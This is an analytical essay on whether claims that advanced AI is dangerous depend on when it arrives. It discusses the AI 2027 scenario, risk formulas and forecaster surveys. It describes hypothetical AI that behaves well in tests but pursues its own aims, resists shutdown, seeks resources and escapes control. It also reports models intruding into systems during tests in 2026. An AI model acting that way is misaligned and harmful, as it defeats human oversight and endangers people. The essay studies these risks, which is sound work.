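# Whether AI Danger Claims Depend on When Advanced AI Arrives

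## Two kinds of claim about advanced AI

Warnings about advanced artificial intelligence usually combine two kinds of claim. A danger claim is about what advanced AI would do, or lead to, if someone built it; a common one is that people would lose control of it. An arrival-date claim is about when someone will build it, and may name a single year or assign probabilities to many. A listener who decides the date is wrong may well dismiss the danger too. In the second half of 2025, a public dispute began over whether that inference is fair, with White House officials on one side.

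Three terms recur on both sides. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Many danger claims depend on misalignment. It is a nuisance in a system with modest abilities, but people might be unable to stop a misaligned superintelligence.

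### The dispute after GPT-5

OpenAI released its language model GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared it to a doctoral-level expert in every topic. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (2025) that the model achieved record benchmark scores, but the launch had technical bugs and many people found the new model worse in daily use. Lovely also wrote that OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning and then had to bring them back.

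On 9 August 2025, David Sacks, then White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). "Doomer" is a dismissive name for people who think AI may cause a catastrophe. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong".

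The two posts make different claims, though people tend to quote them together. Sacks barely mentioned dates in his, which the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted with approval in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He disputed a mechanism, the "rapid take-off", in which the leading model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves its rivals behind and quickly becomes godlike. In his view, the top models scored about equally well on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking one another (which he thought impossible if one of them had taken off), and models were specialising in coding, maths or personality. He added that models set none of their own objectives and needed people to prompt them and check the output. He concluded that the world was heading for a balance of power among many combinations of humans and AI, with no single dominant AGI, though he allowed that this could change.

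Krishnan's post, by contrast, makes a claim only about AGI's arrival date. In *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argued that whether GPT-5 refuted imminent AGI depends on what "imminent" means. He thought Krishnan had a reasonable case if it means within six months or perhaps a year, but not if it means years rather than decades, because GPT-5 was roughly on the existing trend. He also noted that almost nobody had a median estimate (the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived) of 2025 or earlier. GPT-5's failure to reach AGI in August 2025 therefore contradicted a good deal of marketing but hardly anyone's stated forecast.

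The people Sacks had in mind gave their own answer late in the year. For *Hype Correction*, a set of *MIT Technology Review* articles meant to reset expectations about AI, Lovely drew on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on deep learning; Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and the author of *Human Compatible*; and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Because the interviewees are well-known people from one camp, the interviews can show how that camp reacted to a disappointment but not whether it is right.

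Most of them took it calmly. They still thought AGI possible and very dangerous, and some were keen to correct the misconception, as they saw it, that their case had ever required AGI to arrive soon. Russell told Lovely that it "isn't about imminence". That directly answers Krishnan's point. It is a much weaker answer to Sacks's, because someone can doubt that any one system will ever pull far ahead of the rest, no matter when AGI is expected to arrive.

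Most of the people Lovely spoke to said their estimates of when dangerous systems would arrive had moved slightly later over the previous year. The AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." Toner thought the longer trend mattered more. She said people had long expected AGI to be many decades away, but by 2025 most predictions ranged from the next few years to about 20 years out. She thought even a possible arrival within 30 years would justify putting many people to work on the problem.

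Ladish's remark is hard to reconcile with Russell's. If AGI would be exactly as dangerous in 2040 as in 2028, a delay would give people twelve more years of ordinary life, which is worth being glad about, but it would not improve the outcome. "More time" suggests time to do something, and Lovely sums up the group's position as the world being far from ready whenever AGI comes. Readiness can improve, and if it does, a later AGI would be safer and the danger would depend on the date after all. The two remarks are compatible only if Russell meant just that the case for worry does not need an early date. The size of the worry could still vary with the date.

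The argument that advanced AI is dangerous may not depend on an early date, but some of its advocates, as well as its critics, emphasized one. In the same month as Sacks's post, Matteo Wong's (2025) *Atlantic* article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* quoted Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as saying that "we've run out of time" to put adequate technological safeguards in place. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Wong that the world was two years away from something people could lose control over.

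### Claims with a date, claims with a danger

Claims that concern only when advanced AI will arrive, and not whether it will be dangerous, are easy to find. At the end of August 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that "powerful AI" was still on track to be buildable by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's promises, put AGI about 8 to 15 years away, which is 2033 to 2040 counting from 2025. An April 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, gives its forecast in its title. Part of its evidence, the poor scores of leading models on the ARC-AGI puzzles, is now outdated, but the forecast itself remains open until 2030. Each of these forecasts could be correct whether the technology is harmless or lethal.

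The forecasts were also not all about the same thing. Marcus, writing in *The New York Times*, described AGI as AI that is as smart and flexible as any human expert. Lovely describes it as technology that can do whatever humans can do, and better, which is close to superintelligence. A more demanding definition gives a later date, so two forecasters can name different years even when they expect much the same machines.

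The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a danger claim with a condition and a consequence but no date. Anthropic made a much milder claim in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which warned that advanced AI may pose a risk to human existence. In *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*, the Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) quotes the writer Masayuki Hatta's caution that companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits, so the warning is no proof that Anthropic takes safety seriously. The warning is still a claim about danger, as is Sacks's more reassuring prediction of a balance of power.

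Claims that advanced AI is dangerous depend on its arriving at some point, but not on when. The blogger Scott Alexander assumes only this much in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, a reply to the psychologist's doubts about superintelligence. He argues that each generation of models is more intelligent than the one before, and that at some point their intelligence will exceed that of humans. He could be wrong, but because he gives no date, the failure of such AI to arrive by a particular year wouldn't show it.

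Many of the statements that reach the news combine the two kinds of claim. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) reports all three remarks with scorn. A figure like Hubinger's depends on both how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and nobody can work out either judgement from the figure alone. Someone who thinks it is too high may doubt that advanced AI will arrive so soon or that it will be so dangerous.

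### *AI 2027* as a claim of both kinds

The best-known work to combine the two kinds of claim is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the group and led the writing. Alexander, who helped with it, summarised the story in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). In his summary, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, which starts an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI helps to make better AI. AI passes the human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Meanwhile China steals the leading American model and stays close behind, and the resulting arms race pushes both countries to cut corners on safety. Most of the economy runs without human labour by about 2029. If the AI is misaligned,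 it could move against humans as early as 2030. If it is aligned, power falls by default to a small group of technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

Some of this is pure calendar. Superintelligence by early 2028 is an arrival-date claim, and the authors held it loosely. Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028 before publication, that other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and that readers might think of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning roughly that events would outrun it one time in five. (The authors have revised their forecasts since.)

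Other parts of the scenario would still hold if the dates changed. The year 2030 matters only because AI has by then automated enough of the economy to survive without people. If that happened in 2050 instead, the threat would arise then. The arms race is harder to classify. Both countries neglect safety because they are nearly level and events are moving very fast, so the pace of events, and perhaps the decade in which they happen, directly adds to the danger.

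The schedule also shows how little Sacks's evidence could settle. He observed in August 2025 that no model had taken off, but *AI 2027* has only gradual improvement until 2027. The close competition he described is more of a problem for scenarios in which one company pulls far ahead, though even *AI 2027* has a near-tie between two countries, and the tie makes matters worse.

Readers nonetheless tend to take away one prediction. Wong describes the scenario as one in which AI could become all-powerful by 2027 and go on to extinguish humanity, which keeps the "could" but omits the branch where alignment succeeds. Mohamed El Louadi goes further in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a critical review of that year's existential-risk literature. He takes *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* together to claim that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make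 it obsolete within the next decade. The near-certainty fits the book's title much better than it fits the scenario, which a co-author called faster than his median. The decade comes from the scenario, as the book's title gives no deadline. Combining the two works produces a single forecast that would be refuted if neither outcome occurred within the decade.

The mood has changed since late 2025. News broke in July 2026 that an OpenAI model had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and yomoyomo lists later reports of intrusions by Anthropic's and Google's systems. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capability, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind promptly agreed. Sacks was still arguing for light regulation in July, but by then his reason was the strength of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, as Axios reported in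 *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Clark's predicted date for powerful AI is this December.

Some forecasts of when AGI will arrive will turn out to be wrong, which raises the question of which parts of the danger case depend on the date. Suppose AGI arrives in 2045 instead of 2028, the date in the scenario. A misaligned system that no longer needed people would presumably be just as dangerous. It is much less clear that two governments would still be racing, that safety research would still be behind, or that the system would be a descendant of today's language models.

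## What it means for danger and date to be independent

When Russell said that the case for worry "isn't about imminence", he could have meant that nobody can deduce AGI's arrival date from its danger, that news about the date should not change how worried we are, or that delaying AGI would not make it safer. The first claim is easy to prove, but the proof gives almost no support to the other two.

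### Three senses of independence

The statements "the barometer fell this morning" and "there will be a storm tonight" are logically independent, because neither statement, nor its denial, follows from the other or from the other's denial. A barometer can fall without a storm following, and a storm can come without the barometer falling first. Two claims are probabilistically independent when learning whether one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged. These two are not, because a falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming. Two things are causally independent when intervening to change one would make no difference to the other. The barometer reading and the storm are independent in this sense, since holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm. They tend to occur together because falling air pressure causes both.

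Let S be the claim that AGI will arrive by 2040, and D the claim that AGI would cause a catastrophe if built. Probabilistic independence means that P(D | S), the probability of D given S, equals P(D). Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to early and dangerous AGI, 10% to early and safe, 10% to late and dangerous, and 40% to late and safe. She considers every combination possible, but her probability of danger depends heavily on the date. It is 50% overall, 80% if AGI arrives by 2040 (40 out of 50), and 20% if it doesn't. If she had instead given 25% to each combination, her probability of danger would be 50% whether or not AGI arrived by 2040.

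She could have two reasons for assigning a higher probability of danger to early AGI. She may think that haste makes AGI dangerous because companies in a hurry skip safety work, in which case delay would make it safer. Or she might think that early AGI could only come from today's methods, which she distrusts, whereas late AGI would probably come from something better. The date would then indicate the danger without causing it, as a barometer indicates a storm. If 2040 passed without AGI, she should worry less, but a government would not make AGI safer by freezing all research for twenty years and then letting companies continue with the same methods. Her probabilities are therefore enough for deciding how to react to a missed forecast, but deciding whether to slow AI down requires knowing what causes the danger.

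The date of AGI can also affect the danger without changing its probability. A delay might give safety researchers more time but also, over the same years, make powerful hardware cheap enough for careless people to buy. If the two effects were equally strong, early and late AGI would be equally dangerous. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) includes a forecaster who described a similar pair of opposing effects. In the study, people who disagreed about AI risk argued with one another for eight weeks in 2023. One question was how they would react if evaluators found, by 2030, that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. A participant quoted under the alias "Riley" thought such a finding would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also bring the expected dates forward, and added, "I don't know how it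 all washes out."

### Four coherent worlds

Danger and date are logically independent if all four combinations (dangerous and soon, dangerous and late, safe and soon, safe and late) can be described without contradiction. "Soon" can mean by 2040, and "late" can mean after that or never. If nobody ever builds AGI, the danger claim is still about what AGI would have done.

In one scenario where AGI comes soon and is dangerous, a company builds it in 2030 with today's methods while a rival is a few months behind. The system behaves well in tests but pursues its own aims once it is running most of the company's research, and by then nobody can shut it down. Tegmark seems to expect something like this, given the two-year warning he gave in 2025.

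Suppose instead that language models stall and AGI arrives in 2090 by a method nobody has yet thought of, but its makers find its aims no easier to set than researchers do today. AGI would then be late but still dangerous. "James", one of the sceptics in the 2023 study, would have judged the risk very differently if the question had covered the next three centuries instead of this one. James argued that AGI would take longer than people think, and would then need time to become misaligned and a long time to kill everyone. "Blake", another sceptic, thought people could probably build AI capable of making extinction-level technology at some point, but probably not within 77 years.

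AGI can also arrive early and be safe. In such a world, it arrives in 2030 and does what its owners tell it, and where one system goes wrong, many others of nearly equal ability have reason to stop it. The last part is close to Sacks's balance of power, and "Stella", from the study's worried side, listed a version of it among the best arguments against that side. "Flint", a sceptic, held roughly this view. Flint gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI system with a robot body could follow written instructions to assemble a scale model of a Ferrari, a test of general robotic skill. Flint also put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1.1%, whether or not a system passed the test. Assembling a model car is far short of AGI, so Flint fits this view only in expecting fast progress and not being alarmed by it.

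In the remaining world, AGI arrives in 2090 from a design whose aims engineers can read and correct. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known researcher near this position. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a post in which he put the probability of catastrophe below 1%. He also expects human-level AI to need a different design from today's language models, which makes a very early date less likely but doesn't commit him to a late one. Among the forecasters, "Eve" wrote of language models that "their training and alignment are not separate problems". Rosenberg and colleagues list this remark among the arguments that AI capable of causing extinction would need fundamental breakthroughs.

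AGI could be safe or dangerous whether it arrives early or late, so neither an early nor a late date implies danger or safety. The forecasters' views don't prove this, since people can hold incoherent views, but they do show that people actually hold these combinations of views.

Logical independence is easy to prove, but it doesn't rule out a causal link. Some smokers never get lung cancer and some people who never smoked do, so neither fact follows from the other, yet smoking causes lung cancer. Similarly, an advocate who shows that the danger argument does not logically require an early date has answered someone who thought it did, but hasn't shown that the danger would be the same in 2060 as in 2030.

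### Conditional risk and dated risk

Some danger claims depend on the date even in the logical sense. Coxon's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" can come true only if somebody builds a sufficiently capable system by then. Two quantities help distinguish claims like his from undated ones.

Conditional risk, r(t), is the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives in year t. Write f(t) for the probability that AGI arrives in year t; over all years these add up to the chance that it arrives at all, which may be less than 100%. Dated risk, R(Y), is the probability that an AI catastrophe happens by year Y:

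R(Y) = Σ f(t) × r(t), over all years t up to Y.

For each year up to Y, the formula multiplies the chance that AGI arrives in that year by the chance that an arrival in that year ends in catastrophe, then adds up the results. For simplicity, it leaves out catastrophes from systems weaker than AGI and assumes that a catastrophe follows soon after arrival. If ten years usually passed between the two, R(2040) would be too high, because it would include some catastrophes that would not happen until the 2040s. James, who thought that an AI would take a long time to kill everyone, would want this overcount corrected.

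The simplest case is a conditional risk, r, that is the same whatever year AGI arrives. The dated risk, R(Y), is then r multiplied by the chance of arrival by year Y. Suppose r is 30% and someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040. The dated risk to 2040 is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. If progress disappoints and the chance of arrival by 2040 drops to 40%, the dated risk, which is the number a newspaper would report, halves to 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. The conditional risk is still 30%. If AGI is certain to come eventually, the total risk over all time is also still 30%, but some of it has moved past 2040.

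Danger depends on the date if extra time lowers the risk. Suppose again that AGI is certain to arrive eventually, but that the conditional risk is 30% if it arrives by 2040 and only 10% if it arrives later.

| Conditional risk | Chance of AGI by 2040 | Dated risk to 2040 | Risk over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in every year | 80% | 24% | 30% |
| 30% in every year | 40% | 12% | 30% |
| 30% to 2040, then 10% | 80% | 24% | 26% |
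| 30% to 2040, then 10% | 40% | 12% | 18% |

In the last row, the 40% chance of an early AGI contributes 12 points of risk and the 60% chance of a late one contributes 6. The dated risk to 2040 falls from 24% to 12% whether or not time helps. Nobody can tell from that fall alone whether the delay has reduced the danger or only postponed it, because the two cases differ in the risk after 2040.

Like Hubinger's figure, a dated risk combines two probabilities without showing either. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 30% chance of being dangerous if it does, puts the dated risk at 24%. So does someone who gives it a 30% chance of arriving by then and an 80% chance of being dangerous if it does. They will agree on the figure until a laboratory announces AGI, when the first person's estimate will rise to 30% and the second's to 80%.

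Full probabilistic independence between danger and date means that r(t) is flat. A flat r(t) would not prove causal independence, because opposing effects might cancel out. A slope might arise only because AGI built at different dates uses different methods, so it would not prove that delay helps. The shape of r(t) depends on what people do with extra time, which methods lead to AGI and how fast events move afterwards, so logic alone cannot settle it.

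### How surveys and headlines mix the two

"AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040" is a claim about R(2040), while "AI would cause a catastrophe if built" is about r(t). If AGI arrives in 2041, the first claim is false whatever the AGI then does, but the second could still be true. Writers on the subject often confuse the two.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) has a section headed "When Will AGI Arrive?". It opens with a survey in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, in which the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. For views ten years later, it cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers and quotes its finding that between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. It adds a poll in which 46% of *Live Science* readers wanted AI development halted. Neither of these later results is about when AGI will arrive.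 Both could look the same even if researchers had become more afraid of AGI while expecting it later.

Lists of experts' "p(doom)", a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, have the opposite fault, since many entries have no date. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports figures from 0% for LeCun, through about 50% for Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It usefully splits p(doom) into four component probabilities, but describes its own numbers as rough guesses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts give no timeframe, and that some use "doom" to mean extinction while others use it to mean a permanent loss of power. It sets Yampolskiy's 99.9% beside a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave an average extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years. A person who was 99.9% sure that AGI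 would be fatal, but gave it only a 14% chance of arriving within those 100 years, would have given about the same figure as the survey average.

The wording of questions matters too. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in a large survey of AI researchers because he thought the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". As Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* explains, some of the questions required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence, a machine that can outperform people at every task. That is sensible for measuring conditional risk, because respondents who think such a machine will never exist would otherwise give low figures for reasons unrelated to danger. Dietterich's complaint is stronger when applied to the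 reporting. A journalist who leaves out the assumption turns "if we get such machines, there is a 5% chance of disaster" into the larger claim that "there is a 5% chance of disaster". Dietterich may also be right that a questionnaire full of extinction questions makes extinction seem more likely to respondents.

Even questions about the same danger can have different deadlines. *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes that people at an earlier conference estimated only the chance of extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI, whereas the newer survey asked about AI risk more broadly. A lower answer to the conference question could therefore reflect the deadline, the narrower outcome or a real difference of opinion.

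Dated risk also depends on forecasts of when the technology will arrive, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys produce substantially different answers when the question is framed differently. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50% chance of machines able to take over every occupation only by 2116, though the two descriptions sound like nearly the same technology. If the conditional risk is a flat 30%, the dated risk reaches 15% by 2047 using the first forecast and by 2116 using the second, even though only the survey question has changed.

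### How the two beliefs go together in people

Someone could hold any of the four combinations of views on danger and date, but people's opinions may still cluster. The most detailed evidence comes from the study with forecasters identified by aliases. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4's release, so its numbers are historical.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics from an earlier tournament in which each had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, recruited largely on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and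 the concerned group 31. Both groups read background material, argued on a forum, summarised each other's views on video calls and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. Because the researchers chose participants who disagreed, the size of the gap doesn't show how much experts in general disagree. The relevant question here is whether the two groups differed over when advanced AI would arrive or over how dangerous it would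 be.

On one reading, the two groups disagreed almost entirely about the danger rather than the date. Both expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. Dividing each group's dated risk by its probability of arrival gives a rough conditional risk of about 0.13% for the sceptics and about 23% for the concerned group, which differ by a factor of more than 150. Dividing medians from different questions is inexact, but no correction could close a gap that wide.

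The date matters again at a later milestone, however. The forecasters also estimated when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never". Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that AI still couldn't do, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption. If AI can destroy humanity only after displacing it in this way, then the sceptics thought dangerous AI was centuries away. If a sceptic gave such AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2100, a 0.12% risk by that date would imply a 12% risk given its arrival, about half the concerned group's figure. The 1% is hypothetical, but it shows that the same answers can look like a dispute about danger or about dates, depending on which milestone counts as AI's arrival.

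The longer-term estimates fit the second reading better. Participants gave probabilities for a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the human population halving, or average wellbeing falling below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned group (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

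The periods don't add up to the totals because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers. The concerned group expected trouble this century and little after it, while the sceptics spread the risk over a millennium and ended up nearly as worried overall. Many sceptics were quite concerned, and "Gus" remarked that they considered a 1% risk high.

The two groups agreed fairly well that AI would at some point do great harm, which is much less than agreeing that it would end humanity. The 2100 question and the thousand-year question differed in both deadline and outcome. The concerned group's figure for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptical group's. For the wider set of harms by 2100, it was less than five times as high, so most of the narrowing came from counting lesser disasters. The longer period then closed most of the remaining gap.

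Some individuals linked the date and the danger. On the question about models that can copy themselves and evade shutdown, "Xander" gave "Baseline p(x-risk) of 35%, plus 10% for shorter timelines". "Yael", also in the concerned group, put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 21% if a robot could build the model car by 2030 and at about 16% if not. Because both figures are risks by 2100, they would come out the same if Yael's conditional risk were a flat 21% and passing the test raised the chance of AGI by 2100 from 75% to 100%. They therefore don't show that Yael thought early AI more dangerous. Xander's remark can be read the same way. To find out whether people believe r(t) changes with t, a survey would have to give them an arrival year and ask how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived then.

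The participants were also split on what rapid progress would mean. They considered a world in which global economic growth exceeds 15% in some year before 2070, which would suggest very capable AI well before the end of the century. Ten of the 22 said such growth would raise the risk of existential catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some forecasters argued that such growth would show people had learned to control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. Six of the eleven concerned participants said it would lower the risk, so even people who were very worried about AI did not always take earlier signs of powerful AI to mean more danger.

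In a more recent survey, taken in February 2026 before a private conference, 59 leaders and researchers in work on existential risk gave both a date and a risk. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI (defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy) was 2033. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. People with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the differences in risk. Earlier dates make AGI more likely to arrive before 2100, but this probably doesn't explain much of the correlation, because the latest 50% date anyone gave was 2045, which leaves plenty of time on almost everybody's view. Respondents may therefore have thought an earlier AGI would be more dangerous in itself, or some other factor may have influenced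 both answers. The risk question covered disasters from any cause, and nearly all the respondents had already decided that such risks were worth a career, so the result can't be generalized to AI researchers as a whole.

Field surveyed a broader sample of 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and Field reports that this belief was highly correlated with others in the survey. The statement is a poor measure of expected dates because it combines a date with a judgement about what deserves worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 and thinks 35 years is barely enough time to prepare would disagree with it, and so would someone who expects AGI next year and looks forward to it. Elsewhere, Field uses "timelines"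 to mean the dates when people want AGI to arrive. Respondents who took the risk more seriously wanted AGI later, but this doesn't show when they expected it.

Field's averages by profession are more useful. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers scored 1.86 on AGI being too far away to worry about and 1.57 on catastrophic risks being overstated. Academics agreed more with both claims, scoring 3.18 and 3.27. People in industry scored 2.93 and 3.57, so they were slightly less inclined than academics to dismiss AGI as distant but slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated. The differences are small, only about 18 respondents worked in industry, and only around one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. Still, this is the pattern we would expect if some people in industry thought AGI was fairly near and fairly safe.

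When people who expect AGI later also expect less danger, a shared assumption may be responsible. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics relied on the idea that the world usually changes slowly. Anyone who believes this will expect AGI to take over work slowly and people to notice trouble in time, so the same assumption leads to a late predicted date and a low estimate of risk. The concerned group started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Field describes a similar divide between people who see AI as a tool they can control and people who see it as an agent they can't. Such assumptions can make the two opinions correlate in a survey even if the actual date of AGI has no effect on the actual danger.

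Social grouping is the other obvious explanation. People who work together read the same things and trust the same colleagues, so they may pick up a date and a level of alarm as a pair. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the 2023 study, reports that for each group one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Riley, for instance, would have cut a 30% risk estimate to 15% if three of five named alignment researchers had halved theirs. Of the nine sceptics who answered the same question, seven would not have changed their estimates. The researchers thought most participants were treating their peers' opinions as evidence, because people whose reasoning they trust probably have a reason for changing their minds, though simple deference might also play a part. Gus gave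 the alignment researchers' opinions little weight either way because "they seem to think very differently to me".

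## Which premises of the danger argument mention a date

People may pick up a date and a level of alarm together, but we can check the argument for danger itself for dates by looking at its five main premises. The first is that people can and will build AI much more capable than themselves. The second is that an AI can be highly intelligent without having goals that people would approve of. The third is that most goals give an AI reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone switching it off. The fourth is that training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend. The fifth is that people will fail to correct the mistake while they still can. If all five are true, people permanently lose control to machines that have no particular reason to look after them.

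Only the premise that people will build advanced AI is about its arrival, and that premise can be true without a deadline. The date can still matter because the premises about training and correction depend on what researchers and governments know and do when it arrives.

### The premises and the objections to them

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares forecast only that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of the book, lists their reasons: some company executives openly plan to build superintelligence and would profit from it, AI may come to automate AI research, and nothing in physics requires silicon to remain inferior to brains.

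None of these reasons includes a year, and Yudkowsky and Soares decline to supply one. On a page of their book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they compare themselves with Leo Szilard, the physicist who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have known that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They also cite shifting forecasts on the website Metaculus, where users expected the first general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. They consider the date hard to predict, unlike loss of control, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes as an easy call for them.

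The danger argument requires systems that make plans in pursuit of goals. A sceptic can accept that superhuman AI is possible and still doubt that anyone needs such systems, since translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to take any planning. Carlsmith (2021), in his Open Philanthropy report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats this as a real possibility, but answers that planning helps with many of the jobs people want AI to do, and that training may produce a planner even where a simpler system would have been enough. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, likewise starts her outline of the case with the claim that superhuman systems would probably be goal-directed, before looking for flaws in the case. The sceptic's objection has weakened since Carlsmith wrote, because businesses now want agents that can work for long periods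 with little supervision.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) formulated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom argues that an AI could be clever enough to take over the world without being able to work out what is right, contrary to many people's first reaction. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Even if moral facts exist and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, an AI might plan superbly yet lack whatever it takes to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on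 a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version of the thesis by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes one way the thesis could be false. An agent might keep wanting paperclips only if it had a blind spot about how pointless they are, and that blind spot might also limit its intelligence. Even if the thesis is true, it only tells us which minds are possible, not which ones developers will make. Bostrom adds that it doesn't imply developers could easily give a superintelligence the goal of their choice.

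An AI with a harmless-sounding goal may still be dangerous because of what it needs to achieve that goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives". Bostrom quotes his definition of these as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One is survival, since an AI can't work towards its goal if someone has switched it off. Another is keeping its present goals, because an AI with new goals would stop working towards the old ones. Money, computing power and influence also help with most goals. Carlsmith contrasts an AI pursuing such aims with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

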